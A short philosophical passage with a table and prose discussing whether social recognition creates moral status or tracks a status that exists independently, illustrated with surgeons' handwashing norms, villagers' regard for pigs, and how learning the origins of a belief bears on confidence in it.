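| What brought recognition about | If recognition creates moral status | If moral status exists independently |
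|---|---|---|
| Official declarations | They help to establish the status | They tell people what others think, or change the law |
| Conventions and social norms | The status consists in people's following them | They lead people to respect a status, or to ignore it |
| Tacit bargaining | It settles who counts and for how much | It settles how much protection a being gets, which may be less than it is owed |
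| Argument and protest | They persuade people to extend the status | They help people to see who already has it |

Surgeons wash their hands before an operation partly because their colleagues would be appalled if they didn't. This social norm may be the best explanation of why nearly everyone in the hospital does it, including trainees who may not think about germs, but germs were killing patients long before the norm existed. Similarly, most people in a village might spare pigs because they expect their neighbours to disapprove of cruelty, but the pigs' pain could still have mattered when nobody disapproved. The model of the village explains when people start to show regard for pigs, without assuming that pigs do or don't deserve it.

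Learning why they hold a belief about moral status can affect how confident people should be in it. A man who realises that his belief that pigs don't matter comes only from living among people who eat them has learned that he would hold it whether or not it was true. A woman who realises that her belief that pigs do matter comes only from having vegetarian friends has learned the same thing about hers. Neither has learned that the belief is false, but both have a reason to reconsider it. Biologists can look for evidence that pigs feel pain, but no biological test could show that the pain gives anyone a reason to stop causing it.
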